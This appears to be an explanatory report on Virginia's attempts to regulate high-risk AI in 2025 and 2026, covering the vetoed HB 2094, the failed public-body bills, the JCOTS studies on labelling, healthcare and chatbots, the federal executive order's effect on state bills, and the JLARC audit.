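Suppose again that a property company uses a vendor's software to score rental applicants and automatically rejects everyone below a certain score. The Virginia General Assembly's final text would still treat the software as high-risk and impose duties on both the vendor and the company.

The vendor would have to tell the company what the software was for, how it had been tested, what its limits were and how it might discriminate. If the vendor knew that scores depended on zip codes that correlated with race, it would have to disclose that risk and what it had done about it. It would also have to provide enough information for an impact assessment, though not its trade secrets. A vendor that met these requirements would be presumed to have used reasonable care.

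Before using the software, the company would need a risk management programme and an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, data, performance and risk of discrimination. It would also have to make available a summary of how it managed that risk. When someone applied, the company would have to explain which personal characteristics the software measured, how it measured them, why they mattered to the decision, and what part people played in making it.

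Suppose the software finds an eviction record belonging to someone else with the same name, and the company rejects the applicant. Because the record did not come from the applicant, the company would have to tell the applicant the main reasons for the refusal, the software's part in it, and the type and source of the data. The applicant could correct the record and appeal, and a person would review the appeal if that was "technically reasonable and practicable". If the software had scored only the answers on the application form, the act would not require the company to offer an explanation or appeal, even if the scoring was faulty.

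The applicant could not sue under the act. Only the attorney general could, and any fine would go to the Literary Fund, which supports Virginia's public schools. The company might also argue that it was exempt because it was taking steps at a consumer's request before entering into a contract, as companies do with almost every rental application. But it would have to prove that the exemption applied, and the act required courts to interpret exemptions narrowly, so the argument would probably fail.

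### The bills on public bodies

Aird's rules for government became SB 1214 in the Senate, and Delegate Bonita Anthony, another JCOTS member, introduced the House version, HB 2046. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2046* (2025) would have required public bodies to assess high-risk systems before using them and to keep assessing them afterwards. It would also have required the chief information officer to write policies for these systems and publish a registry of them, which would have provided the count missing from the November report.

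HB 2046 defined "substantial factor" more broadly than HB 2094. The AI's output only had to assist in making a decision and be capable of changing it. HB 2046 could therefore apply when a state employee considered a score along with other evidence before refusing someone a benefit, while HB 2094 probably wouldn't cover a private company that did the same with a loan application. Maldonado had wanted other laws to refer to her bill's definitions, but the two bills differed on this central one.

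The bill left out counties, cities, towns and school boards. It created a work group to study how local governments could comply, with a seat for the Virginia Association of Counties, which had asked for one in September.

A proposed section of the state code, 30-88.1, would have required JCOTS to establish an Artificial Intelligence Oversight Task Force. Its experts would have overseen compliance by public bodies and suggested policy changes to JCOTS in annual reports. Of everything in the 2025 bills, the task force most resembled Palissery's advisory committee, though its oversight role went further. The task force mattered because the bill had no fines and let each public body judge whether its own system complied. Without it, outside scrutiny would have depended mainly on the chief information officer and on people reading the registry.

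Lawmakers soon removed the task force from both bills. LegiPlex's *Virginia Senate Bill SB1214 Compare Versions* (2025) shows that the title of the Senate committee's version of 24 January did not include section 30-88.1. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2046* (2025), the version a Senate committee proposed on 12 February, also lacks the section. It was probably removed before the House vote on 4 February, since the summary of the bill the House passed mentions the local government work group but no task force.

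Both bills died, though no senator is recorded as voting against either. SB 1214 passed the Senate 40 to 0 on 4 February, as FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; development, deployment, and use by public bodies, report* (2025) shows. One House committee approved it 13 to 8, but the Appropriations Committee, which handles spending, never acted on it, according to Plural Policy (2025). HB 2046 passed the House 51 to 47 and cleared two Senate committees unanimously. The full Senate then put off its vote on four consecutive meeting days, and the bill failed when the session ended on 22 February, according to VPAP's *High-risk artificial intelligence; development, deployment, and use by public bodies, report* (2025). The bill histories do not include a reason for either outcome.

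### The passage and veto of HB 2094

The business bill had more opponents but got further. It passed the House 51 to 47 on 4 February and the Senate 21 to 19 on 19 February, and the House accepted the Senate's version 52 to 46 the next day, according to VPAP's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025). These margins were close to the Democrats' narrow majorities in the two chambers. Andrews reported in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that no other state legislature had passed a bill of this kind that year.

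Supporters argued that the bill would protect people from unfair automated decisions without burdening companies too much. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition said a company could reuse an impact assessment it had written for a similar law elsewhere. The coalition also quoted Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, who considered the bill notably narrower than Colorado's law, partly because it did not require companies to report to the attorney general.

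The criticism came from a privacy group as well as from business. In its *Letter on H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed HB 2094 on 24 March, the last day he could act on it. In his veto message he argued that the bill would harm job creation and investment, and that its framework was too rigid for such a fast-moving industry. He said the burden would be especially heavy for small firms and start-ups without large legal departments. He also argued that existing laws dealt with discrimination, privacy and the use of data, and cited his executive order and task force on AI.

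The objection about small firms had some merit. The bill as introduced let a deployer adapt its risk management programme to its size and the cost, but the final text dropped that provision and required the attorney general to consider a company's size only when deciding whether to let it fix a violation. Colorado's law, by contrast, exempted some deployers.

The argument from existing law was weaker. HB 2094 covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, but it would have required companies to check for it in advance and tell people about the software. People who do not know that an algorithm has scored them will find it hard to challenge the result under discrimination law. Executive Order 30 did not fill this gap, because it governed state agencies, not private landlords, lenders or employers.

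An override required two-thirds of the members present in each house, far more than had voted for the bill. The House sustained the veto on 2 April. Executive agencies still had to follow VITA's policy, but the policy was based on an executive order that a later governor could withdraw.

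## The 2025 studies of particular uses of AI, and what followed in 2026

After Youngkin vetoed HB 2094, JCOTS studied narrower subjects instead of returning to a general law on high-risk AI. By December 2025, its members had endorsed ten recommendations for legislation on content labelling and healthcare. Eight days after their last meeting, President Donald Trump signed an order threatening to withhold money from states with burdensome AI laws. Most of Virginia's AI bills then stalled in the 2026 session.

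### How the commission chose its subjects

On 7 May 2025 Kuhn told the members that legislators had sent the commission ten bills from that year's session. The staff grouped the eligible bills into four topics but had time to study only three. The members chose AI provenance and labelling, software that sets rents, and the structure of the attorney general's office (JCOTS, 2025). The fourth topic was probably training data, on which the staff later wrote a short brief instead of a full bill study.

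JCOTS's *2025 Workplan* (2025) added four research topics to the bill studies: quantum technology, chatbots, digital inclusion and AI in medicine. The study that led to the most endorsed recommendations therefore did not start from a failed bill.

### Labels that travel with an image

Maldonado's HB 2121 and Ebbin's SB 1417 had died in the 2025 session. They would have required developers of generative AI to attach provenance data to the content their systems produced, and to give the public tools for adding and reading it. Online services would have had to keep any provenance data that came with a file, according to VPAP's *Digital Content Authenticity and Transparency Act* (2025).

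Navya Annapareddy, a doctoral candidate in data science at the University of Virginia and a COVES fellow, studied the bills and presented her results on 3 September. She identified two problems: labelling systems were often proprietary and unable to work together, and consumer protection law had no clear requirement to label content in advance. Annapareddy, in *Bill Study*, made three recommendations:

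- Concentrate on labelling authentic and trusted content, using flexible methods such as authenticity markers and voluntary AI tags.
- Do not require a specific provenance standard.
- Require platforms to make reasonable efforts to carry provenance data forward when people upload or share content.

At the meeting, Delegate Mike Cherry described the problem behind the third recommendation: someone labels a piece of AI satire, and then another platform presents it as true (WVTF, *Virginia legislators take first look at possible AI laws*, 2025).

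Suppose a satirist uses an AI system to make a picture of the governor driving a bulldozer into the state capitol. The system adds a record to the file stating that AI made the picture. The satirist posts the picture on a platform that reads the record and labels the picture. A user downloads it and posts it on a second platform, which discards the record when it compresses the file, so viewers there see no label. Under Annapareddy's proposal, the second platform would have to make a reasonable effort to keep the record. If the record were also tamper-evident, a reader could tell whether someone had altered or removed it.

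The proposal would not help if the user took a screenshot, because the new file would contain no record to carry forward. A caption on the first platform would also be lost unless the information was in the file. Because the state would not choose a standard, the second platform might preserve a record that its software could not read. A platform could also keep the data without showing viewers a label. Annapareddy acknowledged that provenance data may not transfer between platforms or survive editing, but her slides include no test of how often existing records survive.

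JCOTS endorsed the recommendations on 8 October. They were supposed to go into a bill consistent with HB 2121 and SB 1417, but the drafters had a conflict to settle, because the earlier bills required AI developers to mark synthetic content, while Annapareddy favoured voluntary AI tags and a focus on authentic material. Only the rule for platforms clearly matched. Members also asked whether the recommendations conflicted with federal law, two months before Trump's order made that a much bigger concern.

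### Healthcare

For JCOTS's *Limited Study* (2025), the staff reviewed published research and interviewed experts on AI in healthcare. They focused on hospitals and health systems that use AI to support clinical decisions or communicate with patients. Allmann presented the study on 8 October.

The interviews suggested that the main business reason for adopting AI was clinician burnout. Hospitals hoped that generative AI would reduce administrative work and give clinicians more time with patients. They took oversight seriously, but each institution had its own voluntary rules and often depended on several outside vendors. Developers and hospitals both wanted clearer regulation.

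The staff found many gaps in that regulation. The federal Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, mostly for radiology, but many tools that advise clinicians fell outside its rules. Developers did not have to disclose much about how they trained and tested their models. Many tools had not had an outside check, such as a randomised trial, and poor or unrepresentative data could lead to worse results for some groups of patients.

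The staff also questioned whether a clinician's review of the AI's output was a sufficient safeguard. Clinicians may trust a system too much or dismiss it too readily, and they cannot easily check a result without knowing how the model reached it. This view of human oversight was more demanding than the one in HB 2094, under which meaningful human consideration could take a decision outside the act.

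The study relied on interviews for its account of Virginia and did not count AI systems or the patients harmed by them. It focused on established hospitals, so it is less informative about small practices, which may have no specialist staff to evaluate a product. When the members voted on 5 November, they asked about excluding smaller health systems from legislation.

They endorsed all seven of the minimum requirements that the staff had proposed:

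1. Healthcare providers document how they govern AI.
2. Models meet transparency standards.
3. Models meet standards for validation and evaluation.
4. Organisations report adverse events.
5. The law specifies what human oversight requires and who is liable.
6. Patients and the public receive information about how AI is used.
7. An enforcement agency takes complaints, investigates violations and imposes penalties.

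If a hospital bought software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the vendor would have to disclose information about the model and show that it had been properly evaluated. The hospital would need a written process for approving and supervising the software, rules for how clinicians should respond to its warnings, and a way to tell patients about it. If the software missed a case and a patient was harmed, someone would have to report it, and the patient could complain to the enforcement agency.

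The list does not specify how accurate the software would have to be, or whether the vendor, the hospital or the doctor would be liable for the missed case. The staff proposed a regulatory roadmap to work out such details. The state would first consult hospitals, technology companies, academics and regulators, and a designated body would then issue guidance. An agency would collect data on how the rules worked, evaluate them and report to the legislature, which could revise them. Delayed start dates and different requirements for large and small organisations would give everyone time to comply.

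The staff intended the requirements and the roadmap to work together. The commission endorsed the requirements in November but left the roadmap for December, when it made it the main study for 2026. Legislators could therefore introduce a healthcare bill in January, but they would not yet know which agencies could run the process for filling in its details.

### Chatbots, training data, rents and enforcement

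On 18 August, Allmann presented her chatbot paper, a *snapshot*, meaning an overview without recommendations for a vote. It distinguished assistants such as ChatGPT, which help with tasks; companions, which offer emotional support or social interaction; and agents, which can take a series of actions on their own. She covered risks to mental health, privacy, security, jobs and democratic culture. Route Fifty's *Virginia lawmakers weigh risks and rewards of AI chatbots* (2025) reported that Tata doubted lawmakers could easily write effective safeguards, because people who knew they were talking to a machine still became absorbed in the conversation. Tata's concern applied directly to laws that require chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

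The brief on training data covered copyright, consent and exposure to harmful content. Allmann proposed letting the public examine what data developers use and telling people how their own data might end up in a model. These ideas centred on disclosure, unlike Palissery's opt-in proposal the year before. The commission did not vote on them.

Kenn Dela Cruz, another COVES fellow, studied software that recommends rents to landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice had sued RealPage, one supplier of this software. Dela Cruz advised the commission to wait until that case and other pending lawsuits were over before considering his recommendations, and the commission did not vote on them in 2025.

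Kuhn found that three parts of the attorney general's office shared responsibility for emerging technology and that none specialised in it. She recommended a single technology section, with lawyers and support staff, in the office's civil litigation division. On 3 December the commission endorsed a budget amendment for the section and agreed to ask the incoming administration whether it was interested. The section could have mattered for several AI bills that made the attorney general responsible for enforcement.

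### The totals in the annual report

JCOTS reported that it voted on 18 policy recommendations in 2025 and endorsed ten for introduction as bills and one as a budget amendment. The report doesn't list all 18 in one place, but the individual votes add up to 18 if the provenance study counts as three recommendations.

| Subject | Recommendations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and labelling | 3 | All endorsed for legislation |
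| AI in healthcare | 7 | All endorsed for legislation |
| Broadband affordability | 6 | None endorsed; five sent to the Broadband Advisory Council |
| Machines that sell virtual currency | 1 | Not endorsed |
| Technology section in the attorney general's office | 1 | Endorsed as a budget amendment |

Three of the ten endorsed recommendations, those on provenance, were supposed to go into a single bill. The summary puts the number of full commission meetings at five, but the report describes six and numbers both the October and November meetings as the fourth.

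### The endorsed recommendations in the 2026 session

The political conditions for regulating AI looked better than they had a year earlier, because Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, had succeeded Youngkin as governor and Democrats controlled both chambers. According to Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, Maldonado planned to bring back a version of HB 2094 limited to healthcare. Hayes told Elson, of Virginia Commonwealth University's student news service, that lawmakers would also propose mandatory AI labels on certain media.

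The commission did not publish a clear account of what happened to its recommendations. Its papers for 6 May 2026, which open with JCOTS's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026), list "2025 JCOTS Recommendations" for discussion but do not give bill numbers or results. Cardinal News described several AI measures that passed, but none was a labelling law or set minimum requirements for healthcare AI.

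Bills on related healthcare subjects stalled. Senator Saddam Salim's SB 586 would have required health insurers to disclose how they used AI to manage claims and barred them from basing decisions on it alone. HB 668 and SB 269 dealt with AI in mental health care. These bills overlapped with the commission's recommendations on disclosure and human oversight, but SB 586 applied to insurers, while the commission's study had focused on hospitals.

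Legislators voted unanimously to expand the duties of the Division of Consumer Counsel in the attorney general's office to include programmes against AI fraud and abuse. This partly served the purpose of the commission's recommendation to fund a new section of technology lawyers, but it gave the work to an existing division.

### The White House order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and the Department of Commerce to identify laws it considered "onerous". States with such laws could lose the money left over from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme after they had paid for their internet connections.

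VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reported that Virginia's total BEAD allocation was close to $1.5 billion. Hayes said the state had to protect more than $800 million of it. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, but legislators did not know which laws would put the money at risk. Commerce was supposed to publish its evaluation by 11 March 2026 but had not done so when JCOTS met in May.

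Hayes chaired both JCOTS and the House technology committee, which considered many of the AI bills. He required that the bills not conflict with Virginia's consumer data law, create a significant cost that the budget did not cover, or endanger the broadband money. He said his own bill on reselling concert tickets had not met these requirements. The committee postponed SB 586 and Maldonado's HB 635, on companion chatbots, until 2027.

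Maldonado blamed the order for HB 635's failure. She had expected the bill to be safe because the order made an exception for child safety. But that exception concerned which state laws Congress should leave alone, so it did not clearly protect broadband money. In February the White House also opposed a Utah bill that included child-protection plans, and she took this as a warning. Allmann later told Hendrix that the order had a "dramatic chilling effect" and that probably all of Virginia's AI bills had failed or stalled because of it.

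### Other reasons for the failures

The order was probably the main reason for postponing some bills, but Allmann's account is too broad. A few AI measures passed, and Hayes gave other reasons for stopping the rest. He told VPM News that many were premature and technically unsound, and that being the first state to act was not always wise. His test on cost was also unrelated to federal policy.

The Senate faced the same threat but passed SB 796, a chatbot bill similar to HB 635, and a bill requiring candidates to disclose the use of AI in campaign advertisements. The House committee stopped SB 796 and had already tabled a measure similar to the advertising bill. The difference between the chambers suggests that the House committee's caution mattered as well as the order.

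The order also does less to explain why bills on police use of AI failed. It directed officials not to propose that Congress override state rules on a government's own use of AI. That made such bills less obvious targets than rules for private companies, though it guaranteed nothing about funding. Virginia's earlier AI bills covering public bodies had died in February 2025, ten months before the order.

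When the House committee postponed his insurance bill in February, Salim told VPM News that the concerns about federal money were real, but he later told Cardinal News that legislators were using the order as a "smoke screen" while JCOTS and other groups studied the subject. He thought the administration would cut Virginia's funding whatever the state did, and that the attorney general could have sued.

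Events in other states gave Salim some support. The Transparency Coalition told JCOTS in May that Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Nebraska had enacted chatbot safety laws in 2026. Utah dropped the bill that the White House had opposed but passed nine other AI laws, including stronger chatbot rules for minors. But a Louisiana senator withdrew an AI bill after learning that it put broadband money at risk. Virginia's legislators also had to decide before they could see how the administration would treat states that passed AI laws anyway.

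### New studies for 2026

After the session, JCOTS had eight referred bills and a study required by law to work on. Its staff planned different amounts of work on each. They gave the bills on police AI and on disclosures by AI developers only short resource briefs, and expanded the 2025 chatbot snapshot into a larger report on HB 635 and SB 796. SB 586 was not on the list, although Cardinal News had reported that the House committee wanted JCOTS to study it.

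Hayes's HB 797 and an identical Senate bill, SB 384, required the study and became chapters 425 and 426 of the 2026 acts. As introduced, Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have added provisions to the laws governing VITA on independent verification organisations, which would check whether an AI model or application followed good practice for preventing injury and property damage. As with SB 487 in 2024, the Assembly replaced the proposed rules with a study.

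JCOTS had to consider the size of the risks, whether anyone could measure them, which standards and tests already existed, what other states were doing, and the cost. If it recommended a framework, it also had to examine whether the state could license verifiers and whether VITA or another agency could run the scheme. Those questions matter because a weak verifier could make a dangerous product look officially approved. The staff planned to hire a university to do the research, and the report was due on 1 November 2026.

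Allmann presented the chatbot report in August. Her 2025 snapshot had treated companions as a separate type of chatbot, but she now argued that people could form emotional relationships with any chatbot, whatever its maker called it. She told Hendrix that longer conversations seemed to carry more risk. Reminding users that they were talking to a machine might not work, she said, because many already knew, and interrupting an emotional conversation could distress them.

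This was a problem for both referred bills, which relied partly on such reminders. HB 635 also required chatbots to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, which was closer to Allmann's preference for making chatbots safer for everyone. She was wary of relying on age limits, because checking ages could mean collecting more data about children, and adults could suffer the same harms. But she said the research was at an early stage, so the evidence for any particular remedy was limited.

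JCOTS was due to vote on Allmann's recommendations on 8 October. The next day, Thompson (2026), in *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots*, reported that lawmakers had approved priorities for regulating chatbots, focused on child safety, parental controls and mental health. This was almost certainly the commission's vote. If so, the members gave more weight to protections specifically for children than she had.

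Allmann was also working on the roadmap study the commission had chosen in December. Its scope had grown from healthcare to emerging technology in general, and it covered which Virginia agencies could issue guidance, test rules and evaluate the results. She was considering *regulatory sandboxes*, which let companies try a product under temporary, supervised exceptions to the rules, and *sunset clauses*, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it.

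### The audit commission's study

On 16 December 2025, members of the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the Assembly's watchdog agency, authorised a broader study of its own. JLARC's *Artificial Intelligence in the Commonwealth* (2025) required staff to examine how state agencies and universities were using AI, whether employees had the right skills, and whether state policies controlled the risks. It also required them to identify private uses of AI that might need regulation and to coordinate with JCOTS where necessary. In 2026 the Assembly gave JLARC a separate study of AI policies at universities.

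JLARC's study examined how much AI the state government used, a question that Palissery's 2024 report had left open. Scott (2026), in *JLARC*, reported that the agency presented its findings on 13 October 2026 and concluded that the state was "falling short" in preparing for AI. JLARC found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risks, according to Mirshahi (2026), in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*. VITA's 2024 policy had made approval of an AI system depend partly on its risks, so the lack of guidance was a serious weakness in the oversight that Virginia had kept after the government AI bills failed.

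Dickens (2026) reported in *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government* that JLARC also called for more expertise, both to regulate the state's own use of AI and to write AI laws. Several legislators from Southwest Virginia expected the Assembly to act in 2027. Hayes, whose committee had postponed many of the 2026 bills, said that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027, according to Kutner (2026) in *Delegate*.
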